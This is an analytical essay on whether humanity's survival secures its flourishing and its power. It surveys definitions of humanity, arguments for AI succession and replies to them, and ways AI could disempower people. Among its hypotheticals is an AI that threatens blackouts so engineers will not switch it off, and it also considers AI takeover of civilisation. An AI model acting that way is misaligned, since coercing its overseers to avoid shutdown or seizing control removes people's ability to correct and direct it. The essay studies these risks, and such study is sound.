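# Human survival, flourishing and power: whether securing the first secures the others

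## Survival, flourishing and power as three separate goals

People who want to protect humanity from catastrophe usually want humanity to survive, to have a good future, and to keep a say in what that future becomes. Much writing on the subject understandably treats these as a single goal. The events people fear most, such as a pandemic with no survivors, would prevent all three, but other events would prevent only one or two.

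Suppose AI systems come to run the whole economy and every government, and they do it well. People live in comfort forever. They choose their friends, meals and hobbies, and nobody mistreats them. But nothing they decide, alone or together, affects which laws hold, what gets built or where civilisation expands, and they have no way to regain control over those decisions.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish this kind of outcome from both extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They write that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the long-term course of civilisation while people survived and even prospered. They add that handing decisions to machines does not by itself amount to such a loss. People keep their power if they can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement, but in the case above they can do neither.

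### Working definitions

*Survival* here means the continued existence of the species *Homo sapiens*, though some writers would also count altered descendants or artificial minds. Even a few thousand people living in misery would meet this definition.

*Flourishing* is how well the future goes for those who live in it. It is a matter of degree, and authors measure it on different scales. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, measures it as a share of the value of the best feasible future, so a world far happier than ours could still score very low. A more everyday standard is simply whether people have good lives, and this is the one to use when flourishing has to be a yes-or-no matter.

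*Power* is the capacity to bring about what one chooses. For humanity as a whole, it is the capacity to shape where civilisation goes. *Disempowerment* is the loss of power, and it takes more than one form. The people in the opening case, for example, have lost their collective influence, but each of them still decides how to spend the afternoon.

MacAskill draws the lines differently. He uses "Surviving" to mean avoiding near-term catastrophes, and he counts permanent disempowerment as one of them, alongside extinction. By his usage the people in the opening case have failed to survive, although they are all alive. He groups the two outcomes because he wants to separate futures worth roughly nothing from all the rest, and a planet of contented people might well be worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. The people themselves would hardly agree that their situation is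 much the same as being dead, but their objection is difficult to state when one word covers both outcomes. The broader term *existential catastrophe* creates the same difficulty, since it covers both extinction and other events that permanently destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had.

### What "survival secures the rest" can mean

The strictest reading is that survival *entails* flourishing or power, so that humanity could not possibly have the first without the others. A single coherent counterexample refutes this claim, even an unlikely one.

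On a weaker reading, survival makes the other goals *likelier*. In one respect this is true almost by definition. Dead people cannot flourish, so the probability of flourishing is the probability of survival multiplied by the probability of flourishing given survival:

P(flourishing) = P(survival) × P(flourishing | survival)

The probability that humanity flourishes is the probability that it survives multiplied by the probability that it flourishes if it survives. Raising the first factor makes flourishing more likely, as long as the second stays the same and is above zero. The same formula holds for power. But the formula doesn't determine how large the second factor is. If humanity has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of flourishing once it survives, securing survival still leaves flourishing unlikely.

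In practice, a measure that makes survival more likely can also reduce humanity's chance of keeping its power if it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 60% chance of keeping its power, which makes 48% overall. Governments then install a permanent AI guardian to suppress every dangerous technology, and the chance of survival rises to 95%. But because nobody can easily remove the guardian, the chance of keeping power given survival drops to 40%, and the overall chance falls to 38%.

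On the last reading, *a reason to want survival is also a reason to want* flourishing or power. Parents who want a sick child to live so that the child can have a good life already have a reason to want the child fed and educated, even though a cure guarantees neither. Similarly, someone who wants humanity to survive so that future people can enjoy their lives has a reason to care how those lives go. Someone who values the species simply because it exists, as a botanist might value a rare orchid, may have no such reason.

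These readings are easy to confuse. A writer may show that the reasons for wanting humanity to survive are also reasons for wanting it to flourish, and then assume that preventing extinction would achieve both. That assumption needs evidence about how a surviving humanity would behave, which the shared reasons don't provide.

### Which combinations are possible

If each goal is either met or unmet, there are eight combinations. For humans themselves, only five of them can occur.

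| Do humans survive? | Do they flourish? | Do they hold power? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | People live well and decide, through institutions that they can change, what civilisation does next. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Machines look after contented people and take every large decision for them. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Human governments keep full control and spend the world's wealth on endless war. Most people are poor and afraid. |
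| Yes | No | No | AI systems take nearly all the land and energy, and the remaining people go hungry at the edges. |
| No | No | No | An engineered virus kills everyone. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Impossible: the dead neither flourish nor rule. |
| No | Yes | No | Impossible: the dead do not flourish. |
| No | No | Yes | Impossible: the dead do not rule. |

The last row holds even though the dead can have influence. They leave behind constitutions and wills, and an extinct humanity might leave machines that kept pursuing the goals their makers had given them. That influence could be enormous, but it would not be power as defined above, because the dead make no further choices and cannot correct what they left behind. The impossible rows also depend on the restriction to *Homo sapiens*. If artificial minds counted as a continuation of humanity, they might flourish and rule in a world with no human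 beings.

The table describes a future from some date onwards, so it is consistent with people living splendidly for a thousand years and then dying out. It shows that survival is necessary for flourishing and for power but guarantees neither. Flourishing and power do not guarantee each other either, since the people whom machines keep in comfort flourish without having power, and the warring governments hold power although people are not flourishing.

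A critic could reject the second row by arguing that a share in common decisions is part of a good life. The people in the opening case would then be comfortable but not flourishing, and their world would belong in the fourth row. Survival would still entail neither flourishing nor power, because the fourth row alone shows that.

### How public statements and surveys run the goals together

The best-known public warning about AI concerns only survival. In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,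 Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Read literally, the sentence does not apply to the opening case, in which nobody dies. The Center presented it as a way to voice concern about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks", in the plural, but offered no other sentence for signatories who mainly feared a permanent loss of human control.

The most widely quoted survey question combines the loss of survival with a loss of power. AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues how probable it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents give one number for both outcomes. The group's *FAQ* on its methods lists editions of the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

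The newest edition dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the joined question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the outcome a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave it at least 25%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that in the 2023 edition the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

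Portfolio warns readers not to take these figures for the probability of extinction. Each figure is the probability of extinction plus the probability of disempowerment without extinction. An answer of 10% could come from a researcher who puts extinction at 9% and disempowered survival at 1%, or from one who puts extinction at 1% and disempowered survival at 9%. The first would presumably want to spend most on keeping people alive, and the second on keeping them in charge. If some discovery guaranteed that AI systems that seized control would spare human lives, the first researcher could move nine points from extinction to disempowered survival and still answer 10%.

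The single figure doesn't show whether people would flourish either, since the disempowered survivors might be the contented people of the opening case or the hungry ones in the table. The word "similarly" leaves respondents to decide for themselves whether a comfortable loss of power is severe enough to rank with extinction. The spread from 0% to 70% may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what to count, as well as about what will happen. The other 90% of the probability includes bad futures too, such as the endless war under human control, along with every loss of power that is temporary or mild.

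Responses to the 2023 edition hint that researchers do not all see disempowerment in the same light. AI Impacts also asked them to divide 100% among five kinds of impact, ranging from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. As IFLScience reported, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave more than 10% to the combined outcome of extinction or permanent disempowerment, while 38% gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes. This is surprising because "extremely bad" looks like the wider category. Perhaps some researchers can imagine a permanent loss of human power that is not extremely bad. But the two questions are worded differently, which could produce the gap even if no respondent holds that view.

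Reports of the survey often leave out half of the question. The paper on the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, drew on responses from 2,778 researchers. Within days, news outlets ran headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American noted in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 survey as "extinction risk", even though it warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

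Other researchers have since reused the joined question, so their results are ambiguous in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version, from a self-selected audience about to attend an event at Harvard. Kauk put the original wording to 241 large language models, whose median answer was 10%. He also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, but he did not ask which of the two outcomes its estimate covered.

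News coverage in September 2026 mixed the goals in a similar way. After Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that his forecast meant "literally everyone on the planet dying". Both forecasts are about survival. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has extinction in its headline too, but it quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Though Christiano may well think that extinction would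 follow, the quoted phrase leaves open whether it would.

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News and asked about destruction and loss of control separately. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. So at least one respondent in ten thought a loss of control likely without thinking destruction likely. Those respondents may have had quite different futures in mind, because people could lose control of a technology without losing all influence over civilisation.

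## Whose survival counts as the survival of humanity

Whether humanity survives depends partly on what counts as humanity. On the *species reading*, humanity is *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when its last member dies. On the *descendants reading*, it also includes whatever comes from us, however altered, such as people with redesigned genes or minds copied into computers. On the *widest reading*, it is any intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, even life that doesn't come from us. If a virus killed everyone next year and crows evolved to build cities forty million years later, humanity would survive only on the widest reading.

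Most people take "human extinction" to mean the extinction of our species, as the philosopher Torres observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), but many futurists do not. Nick Bostrom, whose papers brought the term "existential risk" into use, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. This is the widest reading, except that it does not require sentience. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. In his view, our descendants could change too much to interbreed with us without any catastrophe having occurred. He has not always used "humanity" this way. In 2009 he wrote that the fate of a species that evolved to fill our place would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

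Toby Ord uses the descendants reading in *The Precipice* (2020). He starts from human beings because they are the only beings known to respond to moral argument, and he extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has used two readings. In a paper with MacAskill, she uses "human" to cover *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not (quoted in Torres, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, 2025). In later solo work, she arrives at the widest reading.

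### Greaves's two definitions

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with a simple definition, Candidate Definition 1.1, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. One fault of this definition is that humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only because the universe will run down until nothing can live in it. Even a humanity that lasted as long as physics allows would end in an "existential catastrophe", so Greaves limits the term to *premature* extinction.

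Greaves also objects to the word "species". She thinks humans are special, from an impartial point of view, because they have a higher capacity for well-being than most other animals and the intelligence to raise populations and living standards and perhaps to settle beyond Earth. Our evolved descendants could have both properties, and so could genetically enhanced posthumans, artificial minds, or a rival species that displaced us. She argues that if they did, their taking over need not be a catastrophe.

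Replacing "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would not quite work, because people who left a ruined Earth and lived well on other planets would then count as extinct. But if the definition ignored origin as well as location, the end of all life from Earth would not count as a catastrophe as long as a distant alien civilisation survived. Greaves adopts Candidate Definition 1.2, under which an existential catastrophe is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She later replaces it with definitions based on lost value, because it leaves out disasters that people survive.

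The move from species to sentient life depends on taking an impartial point of view. Someone who cares about human beings in particular, as parents care about their own children, would lose something in a takeover that Definition 1.2 does not count. The definition has little to do with humans in particular. Greaves thinks that if an AI without feelings wiped out humanity and then created large numbers of beings with good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe. She ultimately wants a long future with many beings who live well, whether or not they are human.

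### Hard cases

The readings agree about a virus that kills everyone and leaves no successors. They disagree about several other futures.

| Future | Species reading | Descendants reading | Widest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* slowly evolves into a new species. | Ends | Survives | Survives |
| Every mind is copied into a computer, and the bodies die. | Ends | Survives, if the copies are conscious | Survives, if the copies are conscious |
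| A few thousand people live on a reserve that machines run. | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Artificial minds replace us and live well. | Ends | Survives, if beings we build count as descendants | Survives |
| Machines without consciousness replace us. | Ends | Ends, if descendants need a moral status like ours | Ends |
| A virus leaves everyone alive but unable to reason. | Survives | Survives | Ends |

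Slow evolution poses a problem for the view that humanity survives only if *Homo sapiens* does. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines natural selection turning us over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* is then extinct, but no generation has died without children and nobody has lost anything. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. The objection is less convincing when the change is fast. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes a scenario in which genetic engineering produces a posthuman species within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. The two species live side by side for a time, and one can mistreat the other. Torres suggests that posthumans might keep people in a pen like sheep, or at home like dogs.

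Copied minds are a problem for the broader readings. In another of the 2015 examples, the first person whose mind is copied into a computer is a religious extremist. The copies multiply, become far more intelligent than people, kill everyone, and then settle the cosmos and live happily. On the widest reading, humanity has survived. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction and adds that our entire lineage has been destroyed. But the killers are copies of a human mind, so humanity has arguably survived on the descendants reading too.

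Torres tentatively proposes to solve both problems by counting the present population together with any future population that we care about. This gives the intuitive answer in each case. However, two people who cared about different successors could agree on every fact about who lived and who died and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct.

The reserve counts as survival on all three readings, which many people will find too generous. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns (2024) describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. She doubts that people who work on existential risk would take comfort in the survival of a few happy people.

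Forecasters sidestep the question of how small a population can survive by setting a numerical threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. According to Torres, the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000, so a population above the tournament's threshold could still die out and one below it could recover. The threshold also doesn't show whether the survivors have any power. If the only people left lived in a reserve, humanity would count as extinct with 4,000 of them but not with 6,000, though in neither case would they have any say over the world outside.

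The last row of the table also comes from Finneron-Burns, who calls the case the Stupid Virus. She suspects that many people would say humanity had not survived it, because the abilities that make humans unique would be gone. Even the widest reading, which admits artificial minds, would exclude billions of living people in this case if taken literally, because they can no longer reason.

Finneron-Burns thinks that many writers define "humanity" partly by their reasons for valuing it. She suspects that most people would deny that humanity had survived in a world where every human being led a wretched life. That usage would make flourishing part of the meaning of survival, so survival would guarantee flourishing, but only by definition. Anyone asking what would happen to the people in that world would need different words.

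### Ending with and without successors

Torres has separate terms for these outcomes. *Terminal extinction* happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, whatever comes afterwards. *Final extinction* happens when the species dies out forever and leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens when there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres uses the terms somewhat differently in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, where "terminal extinction" applies only if there are no successors, and "phyletic extinction" means that our species turns into a new one.

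If an AI killed everyone to turn the planet into paperclips, the 2023 definitions would class this as terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would outlive us and so succeed us. Torres also classes it as normative extinction, assuming that a future of paperclips contains nothing of value. But Grilo (2023), in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, suggests that such a universe could plausibly be good if the AI enjoyed making the paperclips. Unlike terminal extinction, which depends only on whether any people are left, normative extinction therefore depends on a theory of value.

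Torres uses these distinctions to question the *Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that some of its prominent signatories want to avoid final and normative extinction but would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right successors took over. Torres concedes that not every signatory thinks this way. The one-sentence statement leaves the matter open, so people who want to preserve the species and people who hope to replace it could both sign. But a broad definition of humanity is poor evidence of indifference to human beings, because someone can count artificial minds as part of humanity and also think it monstrous to kill eight billion people. Torres allows for this view and compares such killing to genocide.

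### The case for replacement and the replies

Some writers think that we should welcome the end of our species if better successors follow. Shiller (2017) argues for this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out the worst traits that evolution gave us. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, hold arbitrary prejudices, treat each other cruelly and want things that we can never have.

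Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make the lives of later generations much better whenever we can do so at a "comparatively low cost to ourselves", even if our choice changes who will exist. He supports it with the example of climate change. Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet, even though many of the people who suffer will owe their existence to that decision. If we have reason not to make the future much worse for a small gain, he argues, we have a similar reason to make it much better for a small sacrifice. He also argues that artificial beings could turn limited land, energy and materials into more well-being than we can. He concludes that, once we can build such beings, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to them.

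He does not propose to kill anyone or to force the change on people who object. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and says that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to keep having children.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are best for them, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal set by luck. The second is that we should improve human beings instead. He replies that new minds will probably be easier to design than old bodies are to repair, and that human bodies need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial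 beings could be more varied than we are, and that anyone who still values the species could keep a token number of people in small communities. As with the reserve in the table, humanity would then survive on every reading, but almost all the world's resources would go to artificial beings.

Sceptics can reject one of Shiller's assumptions. He accepts that it is reasonable to doubt whether we could create conscious machines, or know that we had. They can also challenge the phrase "comparatively low cost to ourselves". Shiller considers mainly the comfort of the last generations, and he compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Many people want human grandchildren, and want what they have built to pass to people who will care about it. If losing that hope counts as a cost, it is a very large one. Whether it counts depends on whether we see the hope as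 a prejudice or as something closer to a parent's love for a particular child.

Other advocates of AI succession give different arguments. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thinks the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free. His critics want him to justify that near-certainty. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as our "mind children", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton compares AI to children whom we guide until they grow into their own beings. This comparison assumes that the machines would inherit something worth passing on from us. Others say succession is inevitable, but that is no reason to think it would be good.

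Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) is mostly about why successionist views spread. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. A story in which the replacement of humanity is noble or inevitable relieves that tension. Kulveit thinks successionism is both false and dangerous, but he says this explanation does not address whether it is true. The explanation could not settle that question, because people sometimes accept true beliefs because they find them comforting.

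Kulveit's direct objections are in an appendix. He writes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the succession we are likely to get. This is a good reply to Page but not to Shiller, whose thesis applies only once we can design beings who live much better than we do. Kulveit also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would in practice require force or trickery. Shiller rules out force, so this objection does not refute his thesis, but it makes it hard to see when anyone could act on it.

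Kulveit's argument from ignorance applies more directly to Shiller. We understand consciousness and value so poorly that we might replace ourselves with something worthless and be unable to undo it. Kulveit would rather humanity became much wiser first, and he regards a handover that a wiser humanity chose after reflection as a very different matter. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point in a passage Grilo quotes. Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI, one that does not share our aims, that would probably be a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer to build an aligned one, because that keeps every option open.

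Someone can oppose AI takeover without insisting on a human future. In another passage that Grilo quotes, Nate Soares says he would consider a future full of strange artificial minds, having their own sort of fun, a win. He opposes building such minds now because he expects the actual result to be bleak and desolate. He disagrees with the successionists about what AI would do, whereas someone who values *Homo sapiens* for itself would object even if the machines were happy.

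### Arguments that change the meaning of "humanity"

Humanity can survive on all three readings even if every human being is powerless, and on the widest reading even if every human being is dead. An argument that changes readings partway through can hide this. Suppose someone argues that humanity will go on shaping the future if it survives, that we can ensure it survives, and that human beings will therefore go on shaping the future. The first premise is plausible if "humanity" means whatever intelligent life from Earth exists at the time, but the conclusion is about *Homo sapiens*. The argument shows only that someone will shape the future if we keep to the widest reading throughout, and if we keep to the species reading, the people on the reserve are a counterexample to the first premise.

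The same slip can distort a forecast. Suppose there is a 70% chance that people survive, a 20% chance that artificial minds replace them and live well, and a 10% chance that no intelligent life is left. Suppose also that if people survive, they have a 60% chance of keeping their power. The chance that people survive and keep their power is then 70% × 60%, or 42%. A forecaster who counts the artificial minds as surviving humanity will put survival at 90%. If she multiplies that by the same 60%, she will get 54%, which is 12 points too high because it includes futures with no people to hold power.

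## What it means for humanity to keep or lose power

The people on the reserve have no say over the world outside it, but they may decide for themselves what to eat, whom to marry and how to raise their children. Whether they have lost power depends on which kind of power we mean.

### Power over people and power to do things

Political theorists use the word "power" in two main ways. One is *power over* someone, which the political scientist Robert Dahl defined in 1957 as the extent to which A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The other is *power to*, an ability to act or to get results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) attributes this second idea to Thomas Hobbes, who described power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. A castaway alone on an island who learns to make fire gains the power to cook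 and keep warm, but has power over nobody.

Some theorists hold that power over others is one form of the power to do things, namely the ability to impose one's will, while others think the two are different concepts. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2021) argues that social power is a relation between an agent and outcomes, and that not all of it is power over other people. For example, neighbours can together build a bridge that none of them could build alone, without commanding anybody.

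Having power over people need not make them less powerful. In *Rethinking Power* (1998), the philosopher Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable basketball coach. The coach decides how the players train and who plays in which position, but the players consent to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills, help them bond and further their careers. The players gain power because they can now win games they would otherwise have lost.

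### Three ways for people to lose power

Most writing on AI takeover focuses on whether AI systems could seize power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what humans would lose if that happened, and distinguishes three forms of disempowerment.

*Domination* is being subject to another's illegitimate power over what one does. The coach's power would become domination if the players could not leave and he made them play through injuries to earn himself a bonus. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of those subject to it. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, power can dominate people even if the holder never uses it. A kindly master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him, because he could start at any time. By this standard, machines that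 looked after people but could crush them at will would probably dominate them from the start. Bales considers this relatively clear, so he concentrates on *active* domination, in which the holder uses the power.

*Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a good life for oneself. To build one, people need food and shelter, but also the chance to form friendships and do things they find meaningful.

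Bales uses *disenfranchisement* to mean humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. The term has little to do with elections. If one human dictator decided everything on a whim, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be deciding.

An AI could dominate people without taking anything else from them. Suppose a system that runs a stock exchange gains control of the power grid and threatens to black out any city whose engineers try to switch the system off. Its only goal is to keep running the exchange. People live as well as before and human governments still decide the direction of civilisation, but the engineers leave the system on because of a threat that serves only the system.

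Incapacitation requires no threats or orders. Suppose automated mines pump a region's groundwater until the farms fail, and the people who live there can no longer feed their families or find other work. Humanity still has influence over civilisation in this case, because human governments could close the mines but prefer to keep getting the metal.

Bales describes a case of disenfranchisement alone. Humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation. In one version, humans have weapons so destructive that it is safer for the AI systems to leave Earth alone. Nobody gives these people orders and they can live good lives, but they have a say in almost nothing the AI civilisation does.

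Bales leaves it somewhat open whether the galaxy case counts as disempowerment. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether the situation is bad. It takes nothing from a person who wanted only to live well among other people on Earth, but someone who hoped humanity would settle the stars has lost almost everything.

### Whether AI's gain must be humanity's loss

It is tempting to argue that if AI systems gain power, humanity must lose it:

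1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
3. So others, probably including human beings, will lose power.

Bales thinks this argument uses "power" in more than one sense. The first premise is about power over others, which is always held over someone. Strictly, the premise holds only for illegitimate power, since the coach's players are under the coach's power but are not disempowered. But anyone who comes under illegitimate power is disempowered by definition.

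The second premise is about the power to do things. People expect AI systems to seek power because money, energy and technology are useful for almost any goal, and gaining this kind of power need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich can do more than before, and so can the patients. When each premise specifies which kind of power it means, the conclusion no longer follows.

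The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Some resources are limited, so a machine that takes most of the water in a river leaves less for everyone downstream. Using power can also harm people who were never its target. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that someone who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations will have to live with. And an AI might use its abilities to gain power over people. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, by Dung, adds a premise of this sort, which needs its own evidence: AI systems with aims different from ours will try to disempower humanity because doing so would help them achieve many of those aims.

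People can also lose power without any machine gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that disruption alone can cause this. If a fault in automated trading software wiped out a country's pensions, millions of people would lose much of their power to live as they had planned, without the software becoming more powerful.

### Who holds humanity's power

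Humanity holds no office, so it cannot lose power the way a president does in an election. Chin and colleagues define control in general as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A company can usually state its goals and name the people who set them, but humanity has no explicit objectives and no central authority to set them. Its goals emerge from billions of people who argue, trade and imitate one another.

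Chin and colleagues therefore propose to treat humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. They give the ozone layer as an example. Scientists found that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually been recovering. Humanity noticed a problem and changed course without a world government.

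One objection to this proposal is that if humanity's goals emerge without anyone setting them, humanity may never have been in control and so has no control to lose. A test for individual power in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* suggests a reply. Abizadeh (2025) takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what it might want, and asks whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Humanity isn't an agent with a single will, so the adapted test is whether most people would get a different future if they came to want one and went on wanting it. People got the change they wanted with the ozone layer, but they often don't with war, since nearly everyone in two hostile countries may want peace and still have to fight. By this test, humanity has some power over its future, though far from complete power, and could lose it.

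Humanity could also remain able to achieve its goals but lose the ability to choose them. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative. The shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. An experiment on one platform doesn't show that algorithms have changed what humanity wants. But if machines came to shape most people's wishes, people might get everything they asked for while having little influence over what that was. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

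### Changes that are easy to mistake for one another

Humanity as a whole can keep its power even if most people lose theirs. If a hundred people owned every AI system in the world and the systems obeyed them, humans would still decide where civilisation goes, but some eight billion people would have no part in the decision. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts a milder version of this, in which economic power becomes concentrated among some humans but does not pass to machines. Spreading power widely does not necessarily prevent domination either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that domination is pervasive in modern industrial societies even though power in them is widely dispersed.

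Formal authority is also different from influence. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan allegedly written by an AI tool. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone then reportedly added the slogan without submitting it for approval. The managers had the authority to stop the campaign but had hardly any effect on it. A parliament would be in much the same position if it passed whatever machines drafted because no member could follow the text.

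People can have influence without formal authority or effort. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it before he speaks. If machines did all the work of government, people might have power as the godfather does, or they might be as powerless as well-fed pets. They would be idle and content in both cases. The difference would show only if people changed their minds about what they wanted, because machines that acted like the henchmen would then do something else.

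People may also confuse a falling share of influence with a falling amount. Suppose humans own all the wealth today, 100 units, and in fifty years they own 200 units while AI systems own 9,800. Humans would have twice as much as before, so they could probably buy more medicine and better houses. But their share would have fallen from 100% to 2%, and the share matters wherever people and machines compete for something limited. The machines could outbid humans for a stretch of coast, and if wealth buys influence over laws, they could outspend humans there too. People could therefore become disenfranchised even as their power to live well increased. Humans could also keep their entire share while the amount fell, for example if a war destroyed half of today's wealth.

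Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who can still undo a handover have not lost their power. For example, the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant that reportedly did the work of 700 agents. Chin and colleagues report that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. By their account, the chief executive admitted the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna could change course because people who knew the job were still available and the assistant could not block the change.

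A handover of power to machines can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If a country lets machines run its hospitals, putting people back in charge may at first take only a year. After the last experienced doctors have retired, it may take a generation, and by then few patients would accept the risk of switching back. The health minister might still have the legal right to switch the machines off, but she could no longer use it.

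### Whether most people have any power to lose

An obvious objection to worrying about humanity losing power is that most people have never had any say over civilisation, so it is hard to see why they should care whether the officials who ignore them are human beings or machines. If a typical worker quits her job, someone else takes it. Her vote almost never decides an election, and the politician she helps to elect may ignore her. She has no influence over which technologies companies invent or which ideas become fashionable, and even presidents and billionaires have only a little control over these things. Nearly everyone in history has been in her position, and many have found meaning in their families, friends and work.

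The objection is largely right about individuals. An equal share of influence over civilisation would be about one part in eight billion, and hardly anyone would notice losing that. But it doesn't follow that little is lost if everyone loses their share. Suppose twenty people are pushing a car that fifteen could move. If any one of them walks away, the car keeps rolling, but if all twenty walk away, it stops. Abizadeh goes further and argues that a person can exercise power in bringing about an outcome that would have happened without them. If he is right, someone who votes for the winner of a landslide shares in the power that elected her, even though one vote fewer wouldn't have changed the result.

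People also have influence that they seldom use. *Partners and Patients*, a comment on Abizadeh's earlier work, quotes his formula for social power as the capacity to bring something about with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Governments have always needed the assistance of many people, as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and they have to worry that these people might stop. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writes that the system needs people to do the work for now, but that later it won't. A general strike would not threaten a government whose machines did all the work. The worker in the objection may never have gone on strike, but officials may have treated her better because she and her colleagues could strike.

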